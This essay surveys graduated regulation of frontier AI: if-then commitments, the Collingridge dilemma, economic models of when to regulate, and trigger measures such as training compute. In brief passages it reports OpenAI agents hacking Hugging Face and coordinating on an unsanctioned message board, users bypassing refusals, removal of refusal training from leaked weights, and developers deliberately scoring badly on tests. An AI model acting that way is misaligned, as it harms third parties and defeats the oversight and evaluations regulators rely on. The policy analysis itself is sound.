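# Graduated guardrails for AI: regulating a technology whose dangers may grow quickly

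## Why fast-changing risk is hard to regulate

Graduated guardrails are rules that start light and become stricter or looser as evidence about a technology's dangers changes. Lawmakers begin with modest duties, such as testing and reporting, and agree in advance on heavier duties that will apply if serious harm seems close. Other fields already use tiered systems. US authorities sort nuclear facilities into hazard categories, and laboratories that handle dangerous microbes work at one of several biosafety levels, each with its own precautions. But the danger from a microbe usually changes little from year to year. Frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of ability yet reached, change much faster, and their developers often cannot predict what the next one will be able to do.

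### The parts of a graduated regime

A graduated regime has five parts. The measure is what the rule tracks, such as how much computing went into a model or how well the model performs a dangerous task. The trigger is the value of that measure, or the event, at which a stricter step must begin. The monitor, which may be the developer, a government institute or a private auditor, checks whether a model has reached the trigger. The response is the safeguards that then become compulsory. The review point is a date or event, named in the rule, when someone with authority re-examines the rule and keeps, tightens, loosens or ends it.

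Many graduated guardrails for AI build on the if-then commitment, a promise that if a model reaches a stated ability, stated safeguards will be in place before work continues. Holden Karnofsky, who helped to develop the idea in 2023, gave an example in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment. Suppose a model can coach a malicious person through making a chemical or biological weapon, well enough to give that person a substantial chance of success. Its developer may then offer it only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice. The developer must also guard the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) so well that a terrorist group would be highly unlikely to obtain them. A developer that cannot meet both conditions may not deploy the model or even keep a copy. Testing for this ability directly would be unsafe, so testers rely on easier substitute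 tasks. Karnofsky also allows for a "buffer", which means the safeguards start when test results suggest that the ability is near, before anyone has shown that it is present.

Much of the appeal of if-then commitments is political. People who think a model that meets the condition is imminent can sign because they expect real safeguards soon, while those who think it is decades away or will never come can sign because they expect the commitment to require little beyond the tests. But their disagreement over timing may later become a disagreement over whether a particular model meets the condition. Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, built its safety policy on if-then commitments in September 2023. In a post on the policy's third version, Anthropic (2026) wrote that the ability levels it had set in advance had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated".

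### The Collingridge dilemma

The Collingridge dilemma is the standard explanation of why lawmakers cannot simply write the right rule at the start. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, set it out in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. While a technology is young, society can still change its course, but nobody knows enough about its harms to justify doing so. Collingridge wrote that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

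In *Social Control of Technological Risks* (2016), the legal scholar Edward Parson restates this as a tension between knowledge and control. He argues that managing a risk takes both an understanding of its causes and the technical, legal and political capacity to intervene. The two tend to come at different times. Early study can reveal only so much, because a young technology's effects depend on the products companies make from it and the habits people form around it. By the time experience has revealed those effects, firms and customers have a stake in leaving things as they are. The benefits of innovation also tend to be immediate and go to identifiable people, whereas the harms are often delayed and fall on everyone.

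Parson thinks the record refutes a literal reading of the dilemma, which would make regulation futile. Manufacturers put millions of dirty cars on the road before regulators began to clean them up, but regulators largely caught up because new products usually emit substances whose behaviour scientists already understand. Nobody could calculate every path to disaster in civil aviation or nuclear power, but operators could build in many layers of protection because there were few facilities, competent organisations ran them, and hardly anyone opposed strict control in principle. In the 1970s, biologists kept to a moratorium on early gene-splicing experiments while experts assessed the danger.

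Regulators have struggled more with risks whose mechanism of harm was itself a discovery, as when chemists found that common refrigerant gases could destroy the ozone layer. They have also struggled where the damage depends on how people use a versatile tool, and where one name covers a loose bundle of techniques. Parson put AI in this last group. He also counted regulators' catching up as a success only if the harm done in the meantime includes no sudden collapse and nothing irreversible. Much of the argument over AI is about whether that condition holds.

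Collingridge thought control was possible, but Genus and Stirling complain that later writers cite his dilemma and neglect his remedies. He advised decision-makers to prefer choices they can correct, which means keeping several technical options open, keeping down the cost of undoing a mistake, and shortening the time it takes to discover one. He was wary of projects with long lead times and high capital costs, and he wanted monitoring to continue after a technology had become established.

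Parson applies the same idea to law. He argues that controls adopted by governments under deep uncertainty must be able to tighten, loosen or change their scope as knowledge improves. This is close to a definition of graduated guardrails. Such controls would shift authority from elected bodies to technically competent ones, and he concedes that this raises problems of accountability.

Collingridge's own work gives a reason to take that concession seriously. He described a "Kehoe problem", named after the leading authority on environmental lead in the 1930s, whose findings became the basis for a mistaken limit for safe exposure. Regulation based on thresholds could repeat this error, especially when the people who best understand the technology being tested work for the companies that sell it. Collingridge is less helpful on how to solve the problem. Genus and Stirling point out that he never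 explained how to decide who counts as an affected party, or how to give those people real influence against powerful interests.

### The pacing problem

The pacing problem is the tendency of technology to change faster than law. It leaves some activities under rules meant for an earlier generation of products and others under no rules at all. It often appears alongside the Collingridge dilemma, but better foresight alone would not solve it, because a legislature that knew exactly what to do might still act too late.

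Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in his 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in four years AI models went from barely producing one sensible line of code to doing most of the programming at the big AI developers. Congress can spend that long on a single law. Amodei judges governments' recent moves to be at least a year behind the technology. He has an obvious interest in how AI is regulated, and the essay appeared alongside a legislative proposal from his company.

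Amodei argues against legislating early. In 2023 and 2024, he writes, Anthropic could see that AI might one day help to produce biological weapons, but not what form the risk would take or how best to test for it. A detailed law then might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. Anthropic therefore backed disclosure rules first, and it now asks for compulsory outside testing and a government power to block unsafe models. Amodei adds that stronger measures may become necessary if AI comes to resemble weaponizable nuclear material more than it resembles aircraft, though he does not want to adopt them yet. This sequence could be principled, or it could be a regulated company setting its own timetable, but in both cases it depends on someone noticing in time that the next step is needed.

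Evidence about AI risk can quickly go out of date. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial to find out whether its models pose a biological risk, and reported that such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. A regulator who waits for a conclusive study before acting may therefore get results for a model that its developer has already replaced.

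### What AI adds

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) was an early statement of why frontier models are harder to govern than most technologies. Its 24 authors included academics and staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. The paper describes three problems: models can develop unexpected capabilities, they are hard to keep safe in use, and they can proliferate.

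A model's overall performance tends to improve smoothly as developers add computing power and data, but particular abilities can appear suddenly. Examples in 2023 included unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. Researchers dispute how real these jumps are, as Anderljung and colleagues acknowledge. Regulation is difficult either way, because nobody can test a general-purpose model on every task it might perform. A model's abilities can also change after release. Users found that they could get markedly better answers by telling a model to reason step by step, and developers have connected models to search engines and other tools. Years after OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, a user discovered a string of characters that made it malfunction. In Collingridge's account, people come to understand a technology as it spreads, but each new version of a frontier model is again poorly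 understood, even by its developer, until someone tests it.

Safeguards on deployed models are also imperfect. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but users keep finding phrasings that get around these refusals. Developers often cannot tell harmful uses from harmless ones, because the same copywriting skill can be used for an office newsletter or a propaganda campaign.

Proliferation changes the dilemma the most. In 2023 an advanced model cost tens of millions of dollars to create and vastly less to run, so far more people could afford to misuse one than to build one. When Meta offered its LLaMA model to approved researchers in February of that year, users posted the weights on public websites within a week. A Stanford team then spent less than $600 adapting LLaMA to imitate ChatGPT, although later research suggested that the copy fell short of the original. Karnofsky notes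 that anyone who holds a model's weights may be able to undo the training that makes the model refuse harmful requests. Collingridge thought late control was expensive and slow, but nobody can recall weights once they are public, so a check made after a dangerous model's weights are released comes too late.

Anderljung and colleagues call open release an important public good that lowers costs and lets academics scrutinise large models. They ask for restraint only where a model may have dangerous abilities.

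These models are also hard to regulate because they are general. One model may be able to write software, explain biology and carry out long tasks by itself, so a single release can raise several risks at once. Rules for particular sectors, such as policing or power supply, govern known users in known settings, so they don't cover a criminal who has a copy of the weights. Anderljung and colleagues concluded that regulation had to cover a model's whole life, from development through release to later modifications.

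### Four risks in December 2026

Anderljung and colleagues wrote that the models of 2023 did not yet appear to have abilities that posed severe risks to public safety. The case for starting with light regulation depends on that kind of premise, which by December 2026 has to be judged separately for each risk.

Most proposals deal with four risks: biological weapons, cyberattack, loss of control and automated AI research. Amodei wants compulsory testing for all four. The list of risks has changed over time. In 2023 Anderljung and colleagues gave personalised disinformation as an example and did not mention automated research. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a US proposal for official hazard levels, names weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. A regime therefore needs a way to add new risks as well as to increase the duties attached to existing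 ones.

Cyberattack here means using a model to find and exploit flaws in software, possibly on a scale that human attackers could not manage. Defenders can use the same ability to find and repair the flaws first. This risk is widely said to have arrived. Amodei points to Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, as the turning point, and Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) lists AI-assisted discovery of critical vulnerabilities among the once-hypothetical risks that have become concrete. Imposing light duties now and strict ones later therefore no longer prepares for cyberattack ahead of the danger.

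Many proposals group biological weapons with chemical ones. The worry about biological weapons is that a model could give would-be attackers the expert advice they lack, so many more people might be able to cause mass death. The evidence here is less clear. Anthropic said in February 2026 that its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but that those tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. In September, *AI fears hasten calls for regulation* (Gonzalez, 2026) reported that Anthropic had admitted that "threat actors" had used its models to try to develop bioweapons. An attempt shows intent but tells us little about how much the model helped. The risk also depends on safeguards. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security writer's summary, reports that the company marked down its assessment for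 known chemical and biological weapons after disclosing a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its filters.

Loss of control covers cases in which an AI system pursues aims that its operators did not intend (misalignment) and escapes their correction. Smaller incidents have already happened. OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, spent several days hacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and coordinated the attack on an unsanctioned message board, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a research group that evaluates frontier models. In its August 2026 report, Anthropic raised its risk rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to ai.rud.is. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed that part of the report for METR in *Review of the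 "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They describe their review as relatively lightweight, and it relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

Automated AI research means that AI systems do much of the work of making better AI systems. The harm is mostly indirect, since faster research could bring other dangers forward and leave lawmakers even less time to respond, worsening the pacing problem. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models the company had in July 2026 was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed its early warning threshold. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) records that the company revised its threshold for automated research in the same period. Outsiders are poorly placed to settle the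 matter. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the reviewers found most informative, and that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations even for those who could read it.

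## Deciding whether to regulate now, wait or prepare

A government that suspects a technology may become dangerous can impose strict rules at once, wait until the danger is clear, or adopt light rules while it prepares strict ones. Graduated guardrails are a form of the third option. Whether they are the best policy depends on how likely the danger is, how much harm an early rule would do, and how quickly the government could act once it had evidence.

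### Strict rules now

People who want strict rules immediately often appeal to the precautionary principle, which in its strongest form forbids any activity that might endanger the public until its proponents prove it safe. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, quotes one such demand, a 2023 open letter that asked developers to stop training models more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter called on governments to impose a moratorium if developers did not agree quickly. Experts would use the time to write protocols that made advanced systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt".

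Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, reject the strong form of the precautionary principle because it ignores the harm regulation can do. The European Union uses a milder version that weighs the downsides of acting against those of not acting, which Winter and Bullock accept could be compatible with their own approach. They find it harder to dismiss the argument that, if human extinction counts as an infinite loss, even a tiny chance of it outweighs any finite benefit.

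Winter and Bullock make two replies to the argument that AI's possible harms are infinite. First, restraint in democracies may not reduce the danger to the world, because authoritarian states would keep developing AI. Second, powerful AI might prevent a catastrophe, such as a pandemic or a nuclear war, so the possible benefits may be infinite too. The second reply weakens the appeal to infinity, but it doesn't show that the benefits are as likely as the harms. Winter and Bullock admit that nobody can settle this scientifically. They rely instead on the observation that new technologies have usually benefited society in the long run, which is better evidence about ordinary harms than about rare catastrophes.

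### Waiting for evidence

The libertarian writer Adam Thierer defends "permissionless innovation". As Winter and Bullock describe it, the government would enforce existing laws and help industry agree on voluntary standards, but do little else. They take the worry about overregulation seriously, because they think heavy regulation of nuclear power has probably caused hundreds of thousands of deaths by leading countries to burn dirtier fuels instead.

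The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are also cautious about regulation, but for a different reason. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to change the economy because people and organisations adapt slowly. They expect there to be time to respond, and they would rather make society resilient to many kinds of harm than restrict who may have the technology. But slow adoption gives little protection against someone who needs only one copy of a model to cause harm.

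Dean Ball, an American writer on AI policy, made the most detailed case for waiting in Hyperdimensional's *The Timing of AI Regulation*, a 2024 essay for his newsletter. He was arguing against SB 1047, a California bill on frontier models that the governor later vetoed. Ball thought it better to wait for clear evidence, which would produce a more precise law and probably move the federal government to act. To fear that this would be too late, he argued, one must believe all of the following:

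- Models will leap from doing little harm to being able to cause a catastrophe.
- Those models will be uncontrolled, because their developers release the weights or guard them badly, or because a malicious group builds its own.
- Policymakers will remain indifferent while this happens, probably over 6 to 18 months.

Ball found the leap in ability the most believable of these. He doubted the loss of control, because companies such as OpenAI monitored how people used their models and shut down abuse. Two later events make that monitoring less reassuring. Anthropic overlooked a gap in its filters for eleven months, and OpenAI's own agents attacked another company. Neither was a catastrophe, but both involved developers whose models outsiders could not simply download.

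A different objection to his point about indifference is that policymakers could care a great deal and still be slow. Transformer, a newsletter that covered the same debate, considered what would happen if legislation took another 24 months after a model crossed a danger line. That is longer than the whole period Ball had in mind. Ball had already argued that the US government can change course quickly when it feels threatened, as it did in the pandemic, and that it could seize an AI company's computers under the Defense Production Act. But Congress passed that act in 1950, so the example shows how fast a government can use a power it already has, which supports preparing.

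### Radical optionality

Winter and Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, call their alternative "radical optionality". They argue that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now but build up the information, staff and legal authority to regulate well if they have to. Their proposals include reports from developers, protection for whistleblowers, government testing of models, better security for model weights and faster hiring of experts. Taxpayers would bear most of the cost. The plan is "radical" because they would spend almost without limit on such measures, arguing that even a 5% chance of improving the outcome would justify the expense.

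They base this on four assumptions. The first is that there is a real possibility of transformative AI within ten years, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. They say explicitly that they won't argue for this assumption. Bullock (2026), in a shorter version of the essay, extends the period to about 15 years and asks the reader to grant only a small chance. The case for almost unlimited spending depends on this assumption, but the case for preparation can be made without it, since a model could help someone attack a power grid without transforming the economy.

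They also assume profound uncertainty about what such systems will be able to do, what risks they will bring and how to manage them. This fits biological weapons, where Anthropic's tests could not establish whether the risk was low or high. It fits cyberattacks less well because that danger has already arrived, so uncertainty about its details is a weaker reason to hold back, and the government needs to use its options. There is also an unstated assumption that useful evidence will arrive before the harm does. If tests remain ambiguous until a disaster, the government will have kept its options open without learning when to use them.

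The claim that a powerful technology with military uses will inevitably need some government oversight is easier to accept. Winter and Bullock support it with an analogy to nuclear weapons, which nobody thinks private citizens should be free to buy. The analogy holds only if AI will be comparably dangerous. But Ball also expected governments to step in if models became dangerous, so the two sides agree on more than their conclusions suggest. The claim is modest, though, because "some oversight" could mean anything from a reporting rule to a ban.

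Finally, they assume that building the capacity to govern such AI takes years. They point out that private pay can be many times government salaries and that US hiring procedures are slow. Congress enacted only 27 bills in 2023. Money may shorten the process. Britain's AI Security Institute has about ten times the funding of its US counterpart, and Bullock credits it with early successes. This is probably their best-supported assumption. It is also the most important to their argument, because a government that could assemble experts, tests and legal powers within weeks would lose little by waiting.

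### Option value and irreversibility

The economic theory behind this argument began with environmental decisions. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied decisions to develop natural areas that nobody could later restore. The French economist Claude Henry published related work in the same year. They showed that when better information is coming, it can be better to delay an irreversible step that looks worthwhile today. The OECD defines this "quasi-option value" as the value of information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

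Suppose engineers want to flood a valley for a dam. The dam is equally likely to bring a net gain of 60 or a net loss of 40, the loss arising if the valley turns out to contain something precious. Building now is worth 10 on average. If the engineers first wait for a survey that settles the question, they will build only in the good case, which is worth 30 on average. Waiting therefore adds 20, ignoring any losses from the delay. If they could drain and restore the valley for free, they could build at once and reverse the decision if the survey went badly. Being able to reverse a decision is therefore worth more when information is coming.

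Releasing the weights of a dangerous model is hard to undo, like flooding the valley, so even someone who thinks the release will probably do more good than harm has a reason for restraint. But a law can also be hard to undo. Winter and Bullock argue that regulatory systems are "stickier" than people expect, so a government committed to one approach may find it difficult and costly to change course. They cite the US Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, which tried to anticipate the future of home taping and became mostly obsolete almost at once, when the personal computer arrived. Congress is also slow to repeal such laws, because a repeal faces the same legislative delays as a new law.

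Blocking regulation can be just as hard to reverse as regulating. In 2025 a congressional proposal would have stopped US states from regulating AI for ten years, with no federal law to replace theirs. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Winter and Bullock opposed it partly because they thought Congress would probably not lift the ban early or pass a federal law.

Irreversibility therefore doesn't automatically favour either regulating early or waiting. It does give one reason to act early on the most serious risks, because legislators can make a law easier to change, but nobody can recall published model weights or bring back the victims of an epidemic. But deaths caused by a rule that delays a medicine are irreversible too. A government has to compare all these losses, including the ones its preferred policy would cause.

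### Economic models of when to act

The value of waiting depends on where information comes from. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, pointed out that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive with time, whether or not anyone developed the land. Economists who have modelled AI disagree about whether information arrives this way.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, also assume that people learn as time passes. In their model, each sector of the economy can switch to a new technology that grows faster than the old one but may turn out to be disastrous. If it does, some sectors will be unable to switch back. Each year without a disaster slightly lowers μ, the believed probability that one will come. μ falls at the rate λμ(1 − μ), where λ is the yearly rate at which a disaster would arrive if it were coming. With the paper's illustrative values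 of 20% for μ and 0.05 for λ, μ falls to about 8% after twenty years without a disaster.

They conclude that society should adopt the technology gradually, beginning with the sectors where it could do the least damage. In their example, half the sectors cannot switch back to the old technology, and damage is one to five times a sector's output. Full adoption then takes about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it grows at 3.8%. A more promising technology should spread more slowly because its potential damage grows with its abilities. Faster growth also reduces the long-run loss from a short delay. But when potential damage is small, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

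In this model, private companies adopt the technology too fast because they bear only part of the damage. One remedy is to let low-risk sectors adopt it when they choose and keep it out of high-risk sectors until a set date. Acemoglu and Lensman stress that nobody knows the right values, so the years in the example are not a forecast for AI. They also note that if regulation could prevent misuse, faster adoption might be best.

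Gans changes the assumption about learning and gets nearly the opposite result. In his model, people discover harm only by using the technology, and wider use makes discovery more likely. Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 in each period but does damage of 4 if it is harmful, and a planner puts the chance of harm at 30%. Full adoption has an expected loss of 0.2 in the first period, but it also reveals whether the technology is harmful. The planner can then withdraw a harmful technology or keep a safe one, which adds 0.7 on average in the second period, before any discount for delay. This makes adoption worthwhile despite the expected loss in the first period.

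This depends on being able to withdraw AI after adopting it. If adoption is irreversible, Gans finds that a planner who expects AI to be beneficial should be more cautious than before, whereas a pessimistic planner may still allow a little use to learn from it. The harms he has in mind are job losses, misinformation and cybersecurity threats.

Neither account of learning fits every AI risk. It may take wide use to show how a chatbot affects schools. With biological weapons, learning by doing could mean learning from an attack, so most of the evidence has to come from laboratory tests and time. Cyberattacks fall in between, because a developer can give a model to defenders first and see what it finds. Rules with a separate trigger for each risk can allow wide use in one area and restrict it in another, unlike a general pause or a general policy of waiting.

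*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) allows for both kinds of learning. In the model, a company decides how far to scale up a technology and cannot scale it back down. The company may know more than the regulator and may care too little about harm to others. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the regulator gets the best worst-case result from an adaptive speed limit, a cap on scale that changes as evidence comes in. The regulator sets the cap by working out the path it would choose if it controlled the technology itself. A company that knows nothing extra will follow that path. If a company goes more slowly because it has seen a warning, society does at least as well.

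Under one further technical condition, this is also the only one of the rules with that guarantee that the regulator would never have reason to abandon midway, which matters because governments find it hard to bind their successors. This result is close to a formal argument for graduated rules, but it applies to an ideal regulator, who can observe the scale of the technology and completely prevent a company from exceeding the cap.

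Time also helps only if people use it well. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) asks whether a regulator can promise both to cap the monthly risk of catastrophe and to limit delay without knowing how productive safety research will be. (Li Gan is a different economist from Joshua Gans.) His scenario uses judgments by the AI Futures Project, which has proposed ways to pace AI. At full speed, AI goes from automating software engineering to outperforming top experts in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A rival would need about a year to catch up, so development can take at most 30 months.

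Without protection, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so safety research would have to halve the danger almost six times. At Gan's baseline productivity, this would take at least 17.2 months even if all computing power went to safety. If research is less than 57% as productive as that, the work will take more than 30 months, and it will be impossible to keep both promises under any rule.

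Gan finds a policy that keeps both if productivity is at least 0.69 of the baseline. Under this policy, developers spend a year on safety alone and then follow their original path a year late. At that level of productivity, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services. But if safety research achieves nothing, slowing down can make matters worse, because dangerous models remain in use for longer. One set of limits on research computing then raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. Gan describes his figures as judgments, and other forecasters put the risk far below 75%. In a graduated regime, a trigger should therefore start useful safety work as well as a delay.

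Competition between developers also complicates the decision. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race in which developers can cut corners to move *s* times as fast, at the risk of a serious setback. In the model, when the prize is near, regulation helps only if the probability of a setback is between 1 − 1/*s* and 1 − 1/(3*s*), or between 33% and 78% for developers who gain 50% in speed. Above this range developers choose safety anyway, and below it the faster pace is counted in the model as worth the risk. The setback falls on the developer who cut corners in the main version and is shared among the competitors in the extensions, so the lower limit is a poor guide to risks that fall mainly on the public.

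### A worked example

A simpler calculation shows what the choice depends on. Suppose a danger has a 20% chance of arriving and would do damage worth 100 if nothing prevented it. A strict rule costs 10 and prevents all the damage if it is in force in time. Preparation costs 1. Let q be the probability that the rule is in force in time once the danger appears, which is 0.9 with preparation and 0.3 without it. If the rule is late, society pays for both the damage and the rule.

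| Policy | Cost if no danger arrives | Cost if the rule is in time | Cost if the rule is late | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict rule now | 10 | 10 | does not apply | 10 |
| Prepare | 1 | 11 | 111 | 5 |
| Wait | 0 | 10 | 110 | 16 |

The expected cost is the average of the possible costs, weighted by their probabilities. Preparation has an expected cost of 1 + 0.2 × [10 + (1 − q) × 100], or 5 when q is 0.9. Waiting has an expected cost of 0.2 × (10 + 70), or 16.

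The numbers are invented, so the points at which the best choice changes matter more than the totals. Strict rules now become best if the probability of danger exceeds 0.45, and waiting becomes best only if it is below about 0.017, or one in sixty. A person can therefore doubt that AI will become dangerous and still favour preparation. Strict rules now are also best if the damage exceeds 350, even with well-prepared authorities, so the precautionary argument does not depend on assuming infinite damage.

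The same calculation would support Ball's preference for waiting over preparing if an unprepared government had a probability above 0.85 of getting a rule in force in time. His disagreement with Winter and Bullock is therefore largely about how fast governments move, a question that evidence can help answer.

The example favors early strict rules by assuming that they work. Amodei's account of 2023 suggests that they might not, because Anthropic could not yet tell what form the biological risk would take. If a rule written now has a one in five chance of missing the danger, the expected loss from acting now rises from 10 to 14.

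If q with preparation falls below 0.65, strict rules now become cheaper than preparing. A q of 0.9 is hard to reach because four steps have to succeed in turn: someone has to detect the danger, the authorities have to accept the evidence, the rule has to take effect and developers have to obey it. If each step has an independent 90% chance of success, q is only about 0.66 and preparing costs 9.9, almost as much as strict rules now. The case for graduated rules therefore depends on triggers that work in time, and that depends on how long each step takes.

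### Objections to preparing

Critics may suspect that preparation is a convenient excuse for the industry to put off regulation. AI companies have welcomed several of the measures that Winter and Bullock recommend. When the Biden administration proposed a reporting rule for frontier models, the companies it would have covered did not object to the basic idea. Winter and Bullock estimate that the rule would have required about five companies to send one email each every few months. The companies' support may only show that the measures are easy to comply with, but companies that hoped light rules would delay stricter ones would support them too.

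One way to tell the difference is to ask what would change a person's mind. Transformer challenged people who call for "evidence-based" policy to name the concrete findings that would justify action, and suggested that those who refuse may want no regulation. The same challenge applies to radical optionality. Winter and Bullock call if-then commitments useful, but they do not say which findings should trigger which duties. A graduated regime has to specify this in advance. Preparation that never improves the government's chances of acting in time is worse than waiting. In the worked example, if q stays at 0.3, preparing costs 17 and waiting costs 16. Companies may also break their promises when a trigger is met, so the duties need enforcement.

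Libertarians have the opposite worry, that a government with the tools to regulate may look for reasons to use them. Bullock concedes that he cannot promise officials won't abuse new powers. He and Winter would rely on elected politicians to supervise officials, and they deliberately leave broader emergency powers off their list. Powers to test models and hire experts are harder to abuse than a power to seize a company. But a graduated regime eventually includes stronger powers, so this answer covers only its early stages.

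Early rules may also outlast the reasons for them. This is a good argument against rigid rules, but a weaker one if lawmakers can reliably remove unnecessary rules, for instance by giving them expiry dates. In the worked example, suppose lawmakers could repeal the strict rule once it became clear that no danger was coming. If the rule had cost less than 3.75 of its full 10 by then, strict rules now would cost less than preparing. Light rules can disappear too easily. The Biden reporting rule was still a proposal when President Trump revoked the executive order behind it, and officials then abandoned the proposal.

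## Choosing what the trigger measures

A trigger is useful only if regulators can read its measure before the harm occurs and the measure rises with the danger. Lawmakers have six main measures to choose from, but none is both early and accurate.

Companies will also adapt to whatever a law measures. Westover and Sheffield set three requirements for a related definition in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (2026), two of which apply to any trigger. The definition should still work when companies rearrange or relabel their activities to avoid it, and reasonable experts should largely agree on how to apply it to a particular case.

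| Measure | When regulators can know it | How closely it tracks danger | How a developer could game it | Cost of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training starts | Loosely, and less well each year | Build on existing models | Low, with access to records |
| Revenue or spending | Yearly, from accounts | Very loosely | Split the business or relabel income | Low |
| Tested capability | Mostly after training | Closely, if the test resembles the threat | Test without much effort | High |
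| Estimated risk | After tests and a review of safeguards | Most closely, in principle | Choose favourable assumptions | Very high |
| Incidents | After something goes wrong | Closely, but late | Fail to look or fail to report | Low to record, high to investigate |
| Distance from the best model | After benchmark tests | Only while the best models are the dangerous ones | Score badly on purpose | Moderate |

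### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP. For a conventional language model, a standard approximation is six times the number of adjustable parameters times the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters that learns from 15 trillion tokens needs about 9 × 10^24 FLOP. The developer chooses both numbers when it plans the run, so it can report the total before training begins.

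This is the main reason laws on frontier AI began with compute. The European Union chose a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and California and New York chose 10^26. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) adds that there are fairly authoritative methods for counting compute, and that companies running data centres may be able to verify the count. Few developers would have to report anything, since according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year.

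Compute is still a poor guide to danger. Models that handle different kinds of data need very different amounts of it, as the California report points out. Compute also does not reflect how a company distributes its model. Two developers could use the same amount, with one keeping its model on guarded servers and the other publishing the weights.

### How a compute threshold decays

A compute threshold also becomes less accurate over time, because developers keep finding ways to get the same result with less computing. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that the computing needed falls about sixfold a year. At that rate, an ability that needs 10^26 FLOP today would need about 1.7 × 10^25 after one year and 2.8 × 10^24 after two. The requirement would fall below 10^25 after about 15 months. Even if efficiency only tripled each year, that drop would take 25 months.

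Over the four years that Congress can spend on one law, the sixfold rate would cut the requirement by a factor of about 1,300. But the formula probably overstates the reduction over such a range. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. In his invented example, one technique makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 FLOP and four times as efficient at 10^25. A small developer may therefore get much less than the sixfold gain.

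The threshold of 10^26 already misses some leading models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 had used less compute than that, including some that advanced the frontier. The count includes the later stages of training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reports in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without any single run above 10^26. He still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, but companies use large amounts of it for experiments, which a count of one training run leaves out.

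Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, noted that Anthropic's strongest models may still have used more than 10^26. He also lowered his estimate for some other Claude models, which he had put at about three times the threshold. A developer can easily count compute from its own records, but outsiders had been guessing too high.

### Measuring what training achieved

A measure of the finished model would not decay in the same way. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed such a measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), two weeks before Kaplan's post. He wants developers to compare models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training. Pretraining loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Perplexity is e raised to the power of that average. A model that always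 gave the right token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2. Lower perplexity means better prediction. Pachocki suggests "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would not cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. One is that it doesn't measure what a model gains in the second stage, reinforcement learning, when the model practises tasks and receives rewards. Three successive Claude Sonnet models had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's general capability index, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its o3 model but scored 137 to o3's 149. A limit based on loss could therefore have blocked GPT-4.5 while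 allowing the more capable o3.

The relationship between the two measures may also be changing. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that OpenAI's loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in 2022–2025, but capability scores did not speed up to match.

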